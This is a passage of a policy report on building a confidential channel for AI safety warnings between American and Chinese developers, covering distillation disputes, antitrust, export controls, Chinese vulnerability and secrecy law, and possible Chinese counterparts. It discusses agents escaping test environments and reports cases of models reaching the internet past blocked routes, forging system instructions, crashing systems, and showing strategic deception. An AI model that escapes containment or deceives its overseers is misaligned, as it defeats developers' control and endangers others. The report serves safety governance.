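The dispute matters for a relay even if the accusations are exaggerated. The accused companies include some of the developers an American company would most want to warn. If Meserole is right that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, these companies may need safety warnings more than most developers do. But American members might fear that sending them technical information would reward the conduct the members complain about.

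American government support for the Forum's exchange does not solve this problem, because it is support for sharing information about Chinese companies, not with them. Trump administration officials have signalled that they are open to more sharing among AI companies to combat distillation, and the president's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre partly for this purpose.

### Can the Forum track a company and also keep its secrets?

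A Chinese developer would have good reason not to send the Forum a private warning. Suppose it reports that its agents escaped through program P, gives the date, and describes how they behaved. An American member could compare the report with its records of suspicious accounts. If the agents behaved much like one of the American member's own models, that member might treat the warning as evidence of distillation. It could then tell the US government or block more of the sender's accounts.

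The agreement's limits on use might not prevent this. The first of the nine purposes allows members to build profiles of "threat actors", provided they do so for safety and security. Members who believe that distillation is a security threat could argue that this purpose allows them to profile the sender and use the information it shared as evidence against it.

American members face a similar problem in reverse. Signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of requests, are useful only while the people responsible do not know about them. If Chinese signatories could read everything members shared, any that were distilling American models would learn how to avoid detection. Members would probably respond by sharing less with one another.

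There are replies to these objections. The American and Chinese governments regard each other as security threats, but they still agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The existing members compete for the same customers and employees, but they still tell each other about jailbreaks. And a warning that names the faulty program and the remedy, but leaves out the agents' logs and abilities, would reveal little about its sender and give an accuser little to use.

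These replies show that a company can sensibly exchange warnings with another company it distrusts, but not that the same organisation should both handle the warnings and investigate the sender. At a minimum, the Forum would have to keep warnings in a separate system, run by different staff, that its distillation work could not draw on. Its rules would also have to forbid recipients from using a warning to identify, profile, sue or report the company that sent it.

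Chinese companies would then have to trust the Forum to obey those rules, even though American companies fund and oversee it. An outside auditor might help if both sides accepted it. It may be easier for the Forum to remain an American channel and exchange selected warnings with a Chinese counterpart, an option a later section examines. Either way, Chinese developers could copy the agreement's categories and limits on use for an agreement among themselves.

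### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning another organisation, which CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) described as a self-regulatory body that would set safety standards. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the three had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, according to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs.

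Later that month, the planned body was being called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they had first wanted federal oversight and are basing the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and punishes those that break them. Unlike the planned body, it works under a government regulator.

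None of these reports describes a role for the new body in sharing information. If it does resemble FINRA, it would be a poor place to send confidential warnings, because a company that had just lost control of its agents would be reluctant to tell an organisation that could punish it. The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing apart from mandatory reporting for much the same reason. Chinese companies would also object that the new body's founders include three companies working together to detect distillation.

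The body could still help a relay by setting standards for what its members do after they discover a flaw. For example, it could require them to decide within 24 hours whether the flaw might endanger other developers, and to record their reasons if they choose not to warn anyone. Such a rule might have led someone at OpenAI to follow up the early signs in May.

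## Which laws limit what a developer may tell a competitor abroad?

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks under American law alone. A warning between American and Chinese developers would also have to comply with American export controls and with Chinese law on software flaws, data and state secrets. Neither country forbids safety warnings as such, but Chinese rules bar a company from telling a foreign competitor about an undisclosed software flaw, and under American rules the legality of the same message can depend on which Chinese recipient gets it.

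### American antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange is risky if it helps companies coordinate their prices, output or plans. The Act also covers dealings with foreign companies that affect the American market, so it applies to a relay with Chinese members.

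The test message contains no information of that kind. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (Braverman, 2014) quotes its main conclusion, that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement concerned technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. The name of a faulty program and advice to disconnect it would be technical material of this kind.

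However, Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement does not provide a safe harbour, which is a guarantee that a company will not be liable if it stays within stated limits. The statement only explains how the two agencies see the law, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a weak claim can worry a company's lawyers.

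AI companies disagree about whether they need more protection from antitrust law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he said the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that he offered to meet any frontier developer, but none had asked for a meeting.

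This argument is mostly about whether competitors may agree to slow down, which is a much harder legal question than whether they may warn each other. Mondaq treats sharing specific vulnerabilities and incident reports as close to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and discussing release dates or the pace of development as closer to the limits of the law. Safety is a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason not to balance competition against safety. Most of that panel opposed an antitrust exemption, though many would welcome official guidance.

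A warning that advises recipients to pause risky tests is an ordinary precaution if each company decides for itself whether to pause. But if the recipients use the relay to agree to stay paused until everyone is ready, a court might see an agreement to limit development. The relay should therefore accept technical questions and corrections but not circulate the recipients' plans. It should also publish objective criteria for joining, because a small developer shut out of the warnings could complain that larger ones were using safety to keep it at a disadvantage.

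There is also no current general guidance on cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and in February 2026 opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In April, the acting head of the antitrust division declined to comment specifically on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's work against distillation but said that his team monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

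### Does the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protect a relay?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more strongly than the 2014 statement because it is a law that courts have to apply. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes, provided they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and the exchange does not violate antitrust law. The Act still forbids price fixing and exchanges about future competitive plans.

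The Act that provides this protection lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A temporary measure now keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate has not begun debating its own version. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech.

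If the Act lapses again, it will still protect exchanges made while it was in force, but developers sending new warnings could rely only on the agencies' statement. Industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse would also put at risk Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and repair vulnerabilities.

Whether the Act covers a flaw in an AI system depends on what the flaw endangers. Its definition of a threat indicator includes a security vulnerability and a method of exploiting one, so a warning about program P should qualify regardless of whether a person or an AI agent found the flaw. A jailbreak that makes a model attack computer networks may also qualify. The case is weaker for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, because the Act protects computer systems and the information on them, which those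 instructions don't threaten. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, and some lawyers might describe a jailbreak that way. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability would usually fall outside the Act unless it identified a particular threat to computer systems.

The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The definition might settle some of these questions, but it would not by itself extend the protection to dangers unrelated to cybersecurity.

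The Act does not limit sharing to American companies, but it excludes any "foreign power", a legal term that includes organisations directed and controlled by a foreign government. It would probably permit sharing with a privately owned Chinese developer, but probably not with a state-owned one. An opponent in court could still argue that the Chinese government controls a private company in practice, and the American sender would have difficulty disproving this.

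The Act permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which, on an aggressive reading, might override export controls. A company would be unwise to rely on this reading without official confirmation, because violating export law can lead to criminal charges.

### American export controls

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, apply to information as well as goods. They cover unpublished technical information needed to develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair a product. Sending such information to China, even by email, is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, telling it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. A relay based in San Francisco could therefore need an export licence before letting a Chinese employee read some of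 its messages.

These rules generally stop applying to information once someone has published it without restricting who may pass it on. OpenAI did not need a licence to name Artifactory on its website in July, even though Chinese companies could read the announcement. The exemption would not have covered a private message with the same content sent a week earlier. This is a problem for a confidential relay, because the easiest way to make a warning lawful to export is to publish it, which would also alert attackers.

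Companies can usually send unpublished technical information to China without a licence, because most ordinary technical information does not appear on the Commerce Department's control list. The main exception is for recipients on the department's Entity List. A sender generally needs a licence to share with them any unpublished technology covered by the export regulations. By January 2025 the list included Z.ai and companies or units belonging to Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime. An American developer could therefore have been free to send a warning to Alibaba but have needed a licence to send the same warning to Z.ai. The government changes the list often, so a sender would have to check it each time.

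The regulations have separate rules for attack techniques. Since 2022 they have controlled technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences to extract data or take control. To avoid obstructing security work, they make an exception for sharing information about a vulnerability or cyber incident with people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The maker of the vulnerable software clearly qualifies. A rival developer that only uses the software might also qualify, since it would have to secure its own copy, but this is less certain. The exception does not override the Entity List.

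The US government can also impose new limits suddenly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*), and Anthropic shut out all its customers to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that developers may need to check their users' nationality.

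The order concerned access to two models, and a written warning about a model doesn't give anyone access to it. But a recipient often needs to ask what happened, and an American engineer who answered by demonstrating the problem on a restricted model could easily break such an order. Lawyers also have reason for caution, because if the department can bar every foreigner from a product by letter, it could presumably bar them from a relay in the same way.

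### China's rules on unrepaired flaws

Chinese law contains the clearest obstacle to the test message. In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The rules took effect that September and cover software as well as hardware. Different articles apply to different companies:

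- Under Article 7, the provider of a product has to report a vulnerability in it to the ministry's platform within two days of discovering or learning of it. The report has to include the product's name, version and technical features, and the harm the flaw could cause.
- Under Article 8, a company that runs a network has to verify and repair a flaw it finds there. The article does not require it to report the flaw to the ministry.
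- Article 9 restricts how people who discover or collect vulnerabilities may disclose them. Among other things, they may not give an undisclosed vulnerability to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider.

A Chinese developer that finds a flaw in a program may therefore tell the program's maker, even if the maker is American, but may not tell another foreign company such as OpenAI. It also could not avoid the rule by writing to a neutral relay in Geneva or Singapore, because the relay would be a foreign organisation too. The restriction ends once the flaw is public. A lawyer might argue that it never applied to private messages, since Article 9 opens by referring to people who release vulnerabilities to the public, but few companies would want to test that argument against the ministry that wrote the rules.

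The ministry has shown Chinese companies that it expects to hear about serious flaws early, even if they have already told the maker. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free program used in a huge number of other products, and reported it to its maker, the American non-profit Apache Software Foundation. The rules allowed this, but the ministry said that Alibaba had not reported the flaw to it promptly. It imposed a mild punishment, suspending the company for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform.

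The rules also affect warnings from the United States. Article 7 applies when a provider learns of a flaw from someone else, so a Chinese developer that sells a product containing P would have to report an American warning to the ministry within two days. It could not lawfully promise the sender to keep the flaw from the Chinese government. The ministry shares reports with the police and with China's national computer emergency team. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules had probably helped hackers based in China exploit more unrepaired flaws. An American sender should assume that anything it reveals about an unrepaired flaw could reach the Chinese state.

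It is less clear whether the 2021 rules cover jailbreaks. The rules were written for conventional security flaws, and a model that explains how to make a poison does not necessarily have one. A jailbreak that lets an outsider steal other users' data looks much more like a vulnerability. A Chinese developer that was unsure could safely report the jailbreak to the ministry and wait, but this would delay any warning to others.

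### Chinese data and secrecy laws

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts what Chinese companies may send abroad according to how sensitive the data is. Article 21 calls for official catalogues of "important data", and Article 31 subjects exports of this data to special rules. To export it, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can take 45 working days or longer. Under rules from March 2024, companies do not have to treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

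A warning of a few sentences would rarely qualify as important data. The agents' logs are more likely to cause problems because they could contain personal information or details of the networks the agents entered. Article 36 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer would therefore have to consider whether a relay in the United States might pass its messages to the FBI. This is another reason for the relay to keep few records and state exactly when it would disclose them.

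China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, is more severe, but it covers less than outsiders sometimes suppose. Information becomes a state secret when an authority designates it through a legal procedure, so most findings at a private company are not state secrets merely because they would embarrass someone. A developer that works for the armed forces or on government networks has more reason to worry.

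The greater uncertainty comes from espionage law. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers the illegal provision of state secrets and of other documents and data "related to national security and interests". Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners, with a life sentence possible in the worst cases. The Supreme People's Court has defined intelligence to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. A report that a leading Chinese model can break out of its test environment might fit that definition. Prosecutors may never bring such a case over a safety warning, but a Chinese engineer who sent one would be taking a personal risk that an American engineer mostly does not face.

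### The test message from each side

The table shows how both countries' rules apply to the parts of a possible warning, assuming nobody has published the flaw and the sender has no special permission.

| Part of the warning | American sender | Chinese sender |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have escaped from a test environment. Check yours. | Can probably go to any Chinese developer, since it contains almost no technical information | Can probably go, with some risk under secrecy and espionage law |
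| The flaw is in program P. Disconnect it. | Can probably go to unlisted companies. A company on the Entity List may require a licence | Only to the maker of P |
| The steps of the attack | Needs an export review and perhaps a licence | Only to the maker of P |
| The agents' logs and test scores | Needs an export review and perhaps a licence | May need a security assessment, and carries the greatest risk under secrecy law |

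An American developer could thus meet the 48-hour deadline for many Chinese recipients if its lawyers had prepared in advance. Antitrust and export law do not require it to inform the government first unless it needs a licence. In that case, the Commerce Department would learn about the warning before the Chinese developer did, and would probably take weeks to decide. Other laws may require the American developer to report the underlying incident.

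A Chinese developer can lawfully send the warning by splitting it in two. It can send the technical details of the flaw to P's maker, which can alert its American customers. Through the relay, it can say that agents have escaped and what behaviour to look for, without identifying P. American developers would then learn about both the flaw and the agents, though from different sources and perhaps at different times. If the Chinese developer also supplies a product that contains P, it would have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days. Even if it supplies no such product, the Log4j case suggests that it would be wise to tell the ministry no later than it tells anyone else.

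Only some of these obstacles are clear prohibitions. A Chinese developer may not tell a foreign competitor about an undisclosed vulnerability, and an American developer may not send controlled information to a listed company without a licence. Neither may share information that its government has classified. The antitrust risk, the broad wording of China's espionage laws and the uncertainty over whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities instead deter companies from sending messages that may well be lawful. Official guidance could greatly reduce these doubts, but only a licence or a change in the rules can lift a prohibition.

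### What would official permission change?

A business review letter from the Justice Department would be the easiest protection to obtain. A company describes what it plans to do, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a planned platform for businesses to share data about cyberattacks and remedies. A relay's operator could request a similar letter by submitting its message form, membership criteria and limits on use. The letter would reassure companies' lawyers, and courts might find it persuasive, but it would not prevent private lawsuits or authorise any export. Getting one would take months, so the operator should request it before the relay opens.

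The operator could also register the relay under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research and exchanges of research information. Registration guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which concerns agreements to slow development, describes this protection as partial. Registration would protect a relay that passes on technical findings more than it would protect those agreements. However, the law requires a public notice naming the participants, which some Chinese companies might dislike.

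On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors would judge companies' use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and that detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can count in the company's favour. This gives a developer one less reason to conceal from the authorities that an AI system has escaped. But the guidance does not cover antitrust or whom in China a developer may warn, so developers would still need official assurances on those specific points.

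A relay would need export permission in advance, because applying for a licence after discovering a flaw would take many times longer than the 48 hours. The Commerce Department could license a defined kind of warning for named recipients, allowing the program's name, the affected versions and the remedy but not the steps of an attack. It made a comparable exception in 2020, when it let American companies share some technology with Huawei while developing technical standards, and in 2022 it extended the exception to other companies on the Entity List. The department acted because American companies were staying away from standards meetings for fear of breaking the rules, and the meetings went on without them. The case for an exception for safety warnings is at least as strong, although the accusations of distillation would make it harder to defend politically.

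Even with these measures, a warning could be used as evidence in an unrelated lawsuit, a risk that McGregor blames for companies' reluctance to share incident data. Only Congress could provide reliable protection. In 2005 it protected hospitals by making most of the material they prepare for approved patient safety organisations confidential and barring its use in most lawsuits. A similar law for AI would have to protect the warning but leave the underlying facts available to anyone who was harmed.

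A Chinese developer would need written permission from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to share an undisclosed flaw with foreign developers. The 2021 rules do not set out a procedure for granting it. The ministry could amend the rules or approve a Chinese body to decide which warnings may leave the country. Either step would probably give the ministry a copy of each warning before any American developer received one. The permission would also have to cover secrecy and espionage law, which other authorities enforce. Otherwise, an engineer who followed the ministry's instructions could still fear a police investigation.

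## Which Chinese organisations could send and receive warnings?

The Chinese authorities could choose from several domestic bodies if they decided to approve one to exchange warnings with foreign developers. An American developer could write to each Chinese company separately, but a single body could translate the warning, decide which companies need it and collect their questions. It could do the same for warnings from Chinese developers to American ones.

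The counterpart would need three things:

- Access: developers have to read its messages promptly and trust it with their own.
- Technical skill: its staff have to be able to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.
- Permission: the authorities have to let it exchange safety information with foreigners, because Chinese law bars companies from telling a foreign competitor about an undisclosed software flaw.

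No Chinese organisation clearly has all three.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association was China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from 2023. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Chinese officials wanted an invitation to a new international network of these institutes, and foreign contacts told them they would first need their own institute. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the institute, and the outcome was an association of existing organisations, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

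None of its eight founding members is a commercial AI developer. They are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have the structure to test models itself. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its leaders, who include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet, credibly claimed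 government support, though the exact relationship was unclear.

By late 2026 the association was more active, but its role had changed little. Sheehan heard that it now comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, although it is not formally part of the government. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing and standards for advanced AI, with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, including American delegates. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the association will continue to research evaluation methods, promote standards and talk to foreign safety institutes while "representing China". That account includes no duty to test companies' models or handle incidents, and Sheehan doubts the association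 has any power beyond that of its members.

The association could therefore vouch to foreigners for a warning better than any other candidate. But if the test message arrived there on a Saturday night, somebody would still have to find a member organisation that knew whom to call at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### The industry alliance and its safety commitments

The AI Industry Alliance of China has closer ties to companies and is also close to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that a former vice minister chairs its strategic committee and that a serving ministry official attended the alliance's February meeting. An executive from a state-owned food company also attended, which suggests that the alliance reaches well beyond AI developers.

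In December 2024 the alliance published voluntary AI safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed them, according to Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Singer saw in them a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers. China Media Project is more sceptical in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), because "safety" in Chinese standards also covers control of political content. Two companies that promise safe models may therefore mean quite different things.

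*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes how the association reissued the commitments in a slightly expanded form in July 2025. DeepSeek did not sign this version. Chinese companies that signed earlier international commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 had not fulfilled them by October 2025. Neither version of the Chinese commitments is known to include a promise to warn other developers, in China or abroad, about a danger. The next revision would be a natural place to add one.

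The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does much of the alliance's technical work. It belongs to the ministry and is one of the association's eight founders. CAICT tests Chinese models for safety, and the alliance helps it persuade companies to take part. In July 2025, CAICT released results for 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the tests have found serious risks but that CAICT omits company names from most of the results it reports.

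CAICT knows whose model failed and tells others about the failure without naming the company. A clearinghouse that relays warnings would have to do the same, so CAICT's experience is useful, even though the anonymity frustrates anyone who wants to know which models are dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because a company that submits a model for testing expects someone to look for faults in it, whereas a company that reports an escape is volunteering bad news.

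### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a large state-backed research institute that develops AI and studies its dangers. In July 2025 it evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of severe risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article that QOSHE republished. The evaluation is good evidence of technical skill, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. Judging the test message would also require confirming a flaw in a software package within hours, which is a different skill.

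The laboratory also has influence over standards through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the laboratory develops AI itself, so Chinese companies might hesitate to tell it about their own failures.

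Concordia AI doesn't have that conflict. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes it as a social enterprise based in Beijing. It evaluates models independently and publishes the results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and it and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing AI risks. It also publishes regularly in English about Chinese AI policy, so it already does some of the explaining a relay's staff would have to do. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control, the sort of danger the test message describes, was not.

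Concordia's difficulties are money and authority. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese law requires charities to work under the Communist Party's leadership, and the government prefers donors to support approved services such as schools and health care. That leaves the state to lead on AI safety. Foreign donors could pay for a relay's Chinese office, but officials might then see it as a foreign project. Concordia could more easily translate and explain warnings for an official body than receive them on its own authority.

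### The state vulnerability databases

China's state vulnerability databases, which collect flaws in software and hardware, have begun to receive flaws that AI models find. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified, and claimed to include only ones that were already public. The company later removed the list from its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through the state databases.

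It is less certain whether the databases accept reports of flaws in AI models themselves, such as jailbreaks. They would clearly accept a report of the flaw in program P, but they might not accept one of the agents' escape.

The databases would also be poor counterparts because they serve the Chinese authorities first. But a Chinese developer might have to report a flaw to these databases anyway, so a relay would have to work alongside them.

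### Which candidate comes closest?

The ratings below are a judgement based on what each organisation does now.

| Organisation | Access to developers | Technical skill | Permission to exchange warnings abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Indirect, through its members | Through its members | Represents China abroad, but with no known authority over warnings |
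| AI Industry Alliance, with CAICT | Good | Good at testing models | Would need its ministry's approval |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Partial, since it also develops AI | Good at testing models | None known |
| Concordia AI | Partial | Good at testing models from outside | None known |
| State vulnerability databases | Good | Good for software, unclear for AI models | None known |

CAICT is best placed to send and receive warnings. It already tests companies' models, belongs to the association that speaks for China abroad, and answers to the ministry that could permit details of an undisclosed flaw to leave the country. The association could sign the agreement while CAICT's staff handled the messages.

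The drawback is that officials would probably read everything. This matters less to an American sender than it seems to, since some Chinese recipients would have to report the flaw to the ministry anyway. A Chinese sender would take a greater risk, because it would be admitting a failure to a body under the ministry, which suspended Alibaba's cloud division from a partnership over the Log4j flaw. It might say nothing unless the ministry promised not to punish it for what it reported.

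### How open are Chinese developers about safety?

A counterpart can pass on only what developers tell it, and developers publish little. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in September that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. The figure comes from Concordia AI, whose annual *State of AI Safety in China* report came out on 14 July. A developer counts among the five even if it published results with only one release. Thorbecke does not explain how Concordia chose the ten companies or what it accepted as a result.

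SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, produced a much lower figure in October by counting models instead of companies. It examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* article gives the results:

- 31 models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that readers could match to that model.
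- Nine, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch.
- No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

SemiAnalysis searched model descriptions, release notes and technical reports. It counted a disclosure if it gave a number or a substantial finding on a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested its model. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its smaller versions, and that 116 of the 857 were research models.

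The two figures are compatible. A developer that published thorough results for one model and nothing for 99 others would count as open in Concordia's figure, but only 1% of its models would count in SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis's stricter method also makes companies that release many versions look worse. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety, and it gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

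Neither count measures how much companies test in private, and a relay is meant for information they would rather not publish. Some companies' technical papers suggest that they watch their agents closely. Colville found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all reported agents using network access from their test environments to look for answers outside. DeepSeek's model reached GitHub, a code-sharing site, after the company had blocked other routes to it. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and crashed internal systems. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing.

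None of these papers describes agents breaking out of a properly secured environment or into another company's systems, but the incidents resemble the early signs that OpenAI's staff missed in May. Prompt notice of the incidents could have helped other developers. A technical paper comes out too late to provide that, and the company decides what to include. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to inform the public.

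Two things would discourage a Chinese developer from sending a warning abroad. First, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, so they may ignore a voluntary relay until a regulator tells them to use it. Some of the people Asia Society spoke to also blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. Second, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues from China's handling of COVID-19 that Beijing might respond to a major AI incident with secrecy. Her prediction is based on a single, very different case, but it does suggest that a relay should begin with near misses and minor flaws, which give officials less reason to step in.

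### Who in Beijing could approve a message?

Several ministries share authority over AI, and a single warning could concern most of them. The table combines Sheehan's account of their roles with the laws discussed earlier. The last column is a judgement.

| Body | Main role in AI | What it might want to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Whether a model's behaviour may be described to foreigners |
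| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses, standards and testing | Whether an undisclosed software flaw may leave the country |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence, and testing related to cyber vulnerabilities | Whether the message reveals secrets or intelligence |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International AI diplomacy | Who may speak for China |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates AI policy among ministries | Whose view prevails |

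The planning commission could use its coordinating role to resolve disagreements between the others, but the government has never announced that role, and Sheehan is unsure how well it works. The ministries also lack final authority. The Cyberspace Administration, for instance, is the office of a Communist Party commission led by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

Sheehan finds that the Chinese officials and experts best able to deal with Americans often have little power, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or desire to do so. The association belongs to the first group and the Cyberspace Administration to the second. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* identifies a similar split between bodies that understand testing and bodies that can authorise action. It warns that an endorsement from national leaders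 produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies are able to follow it up.

No Chinese developer could collect five approvals within 48 hours, so the ministries would have to agree beforehand on a class of warnings that CAICT or another body could send without further approval. The easiest class to approve would be alerts that report only that agents have escaped and don't describe any undisclosed flaw. Warnings that named the faulty program would need consent from the industry ministry and probably from the security services.

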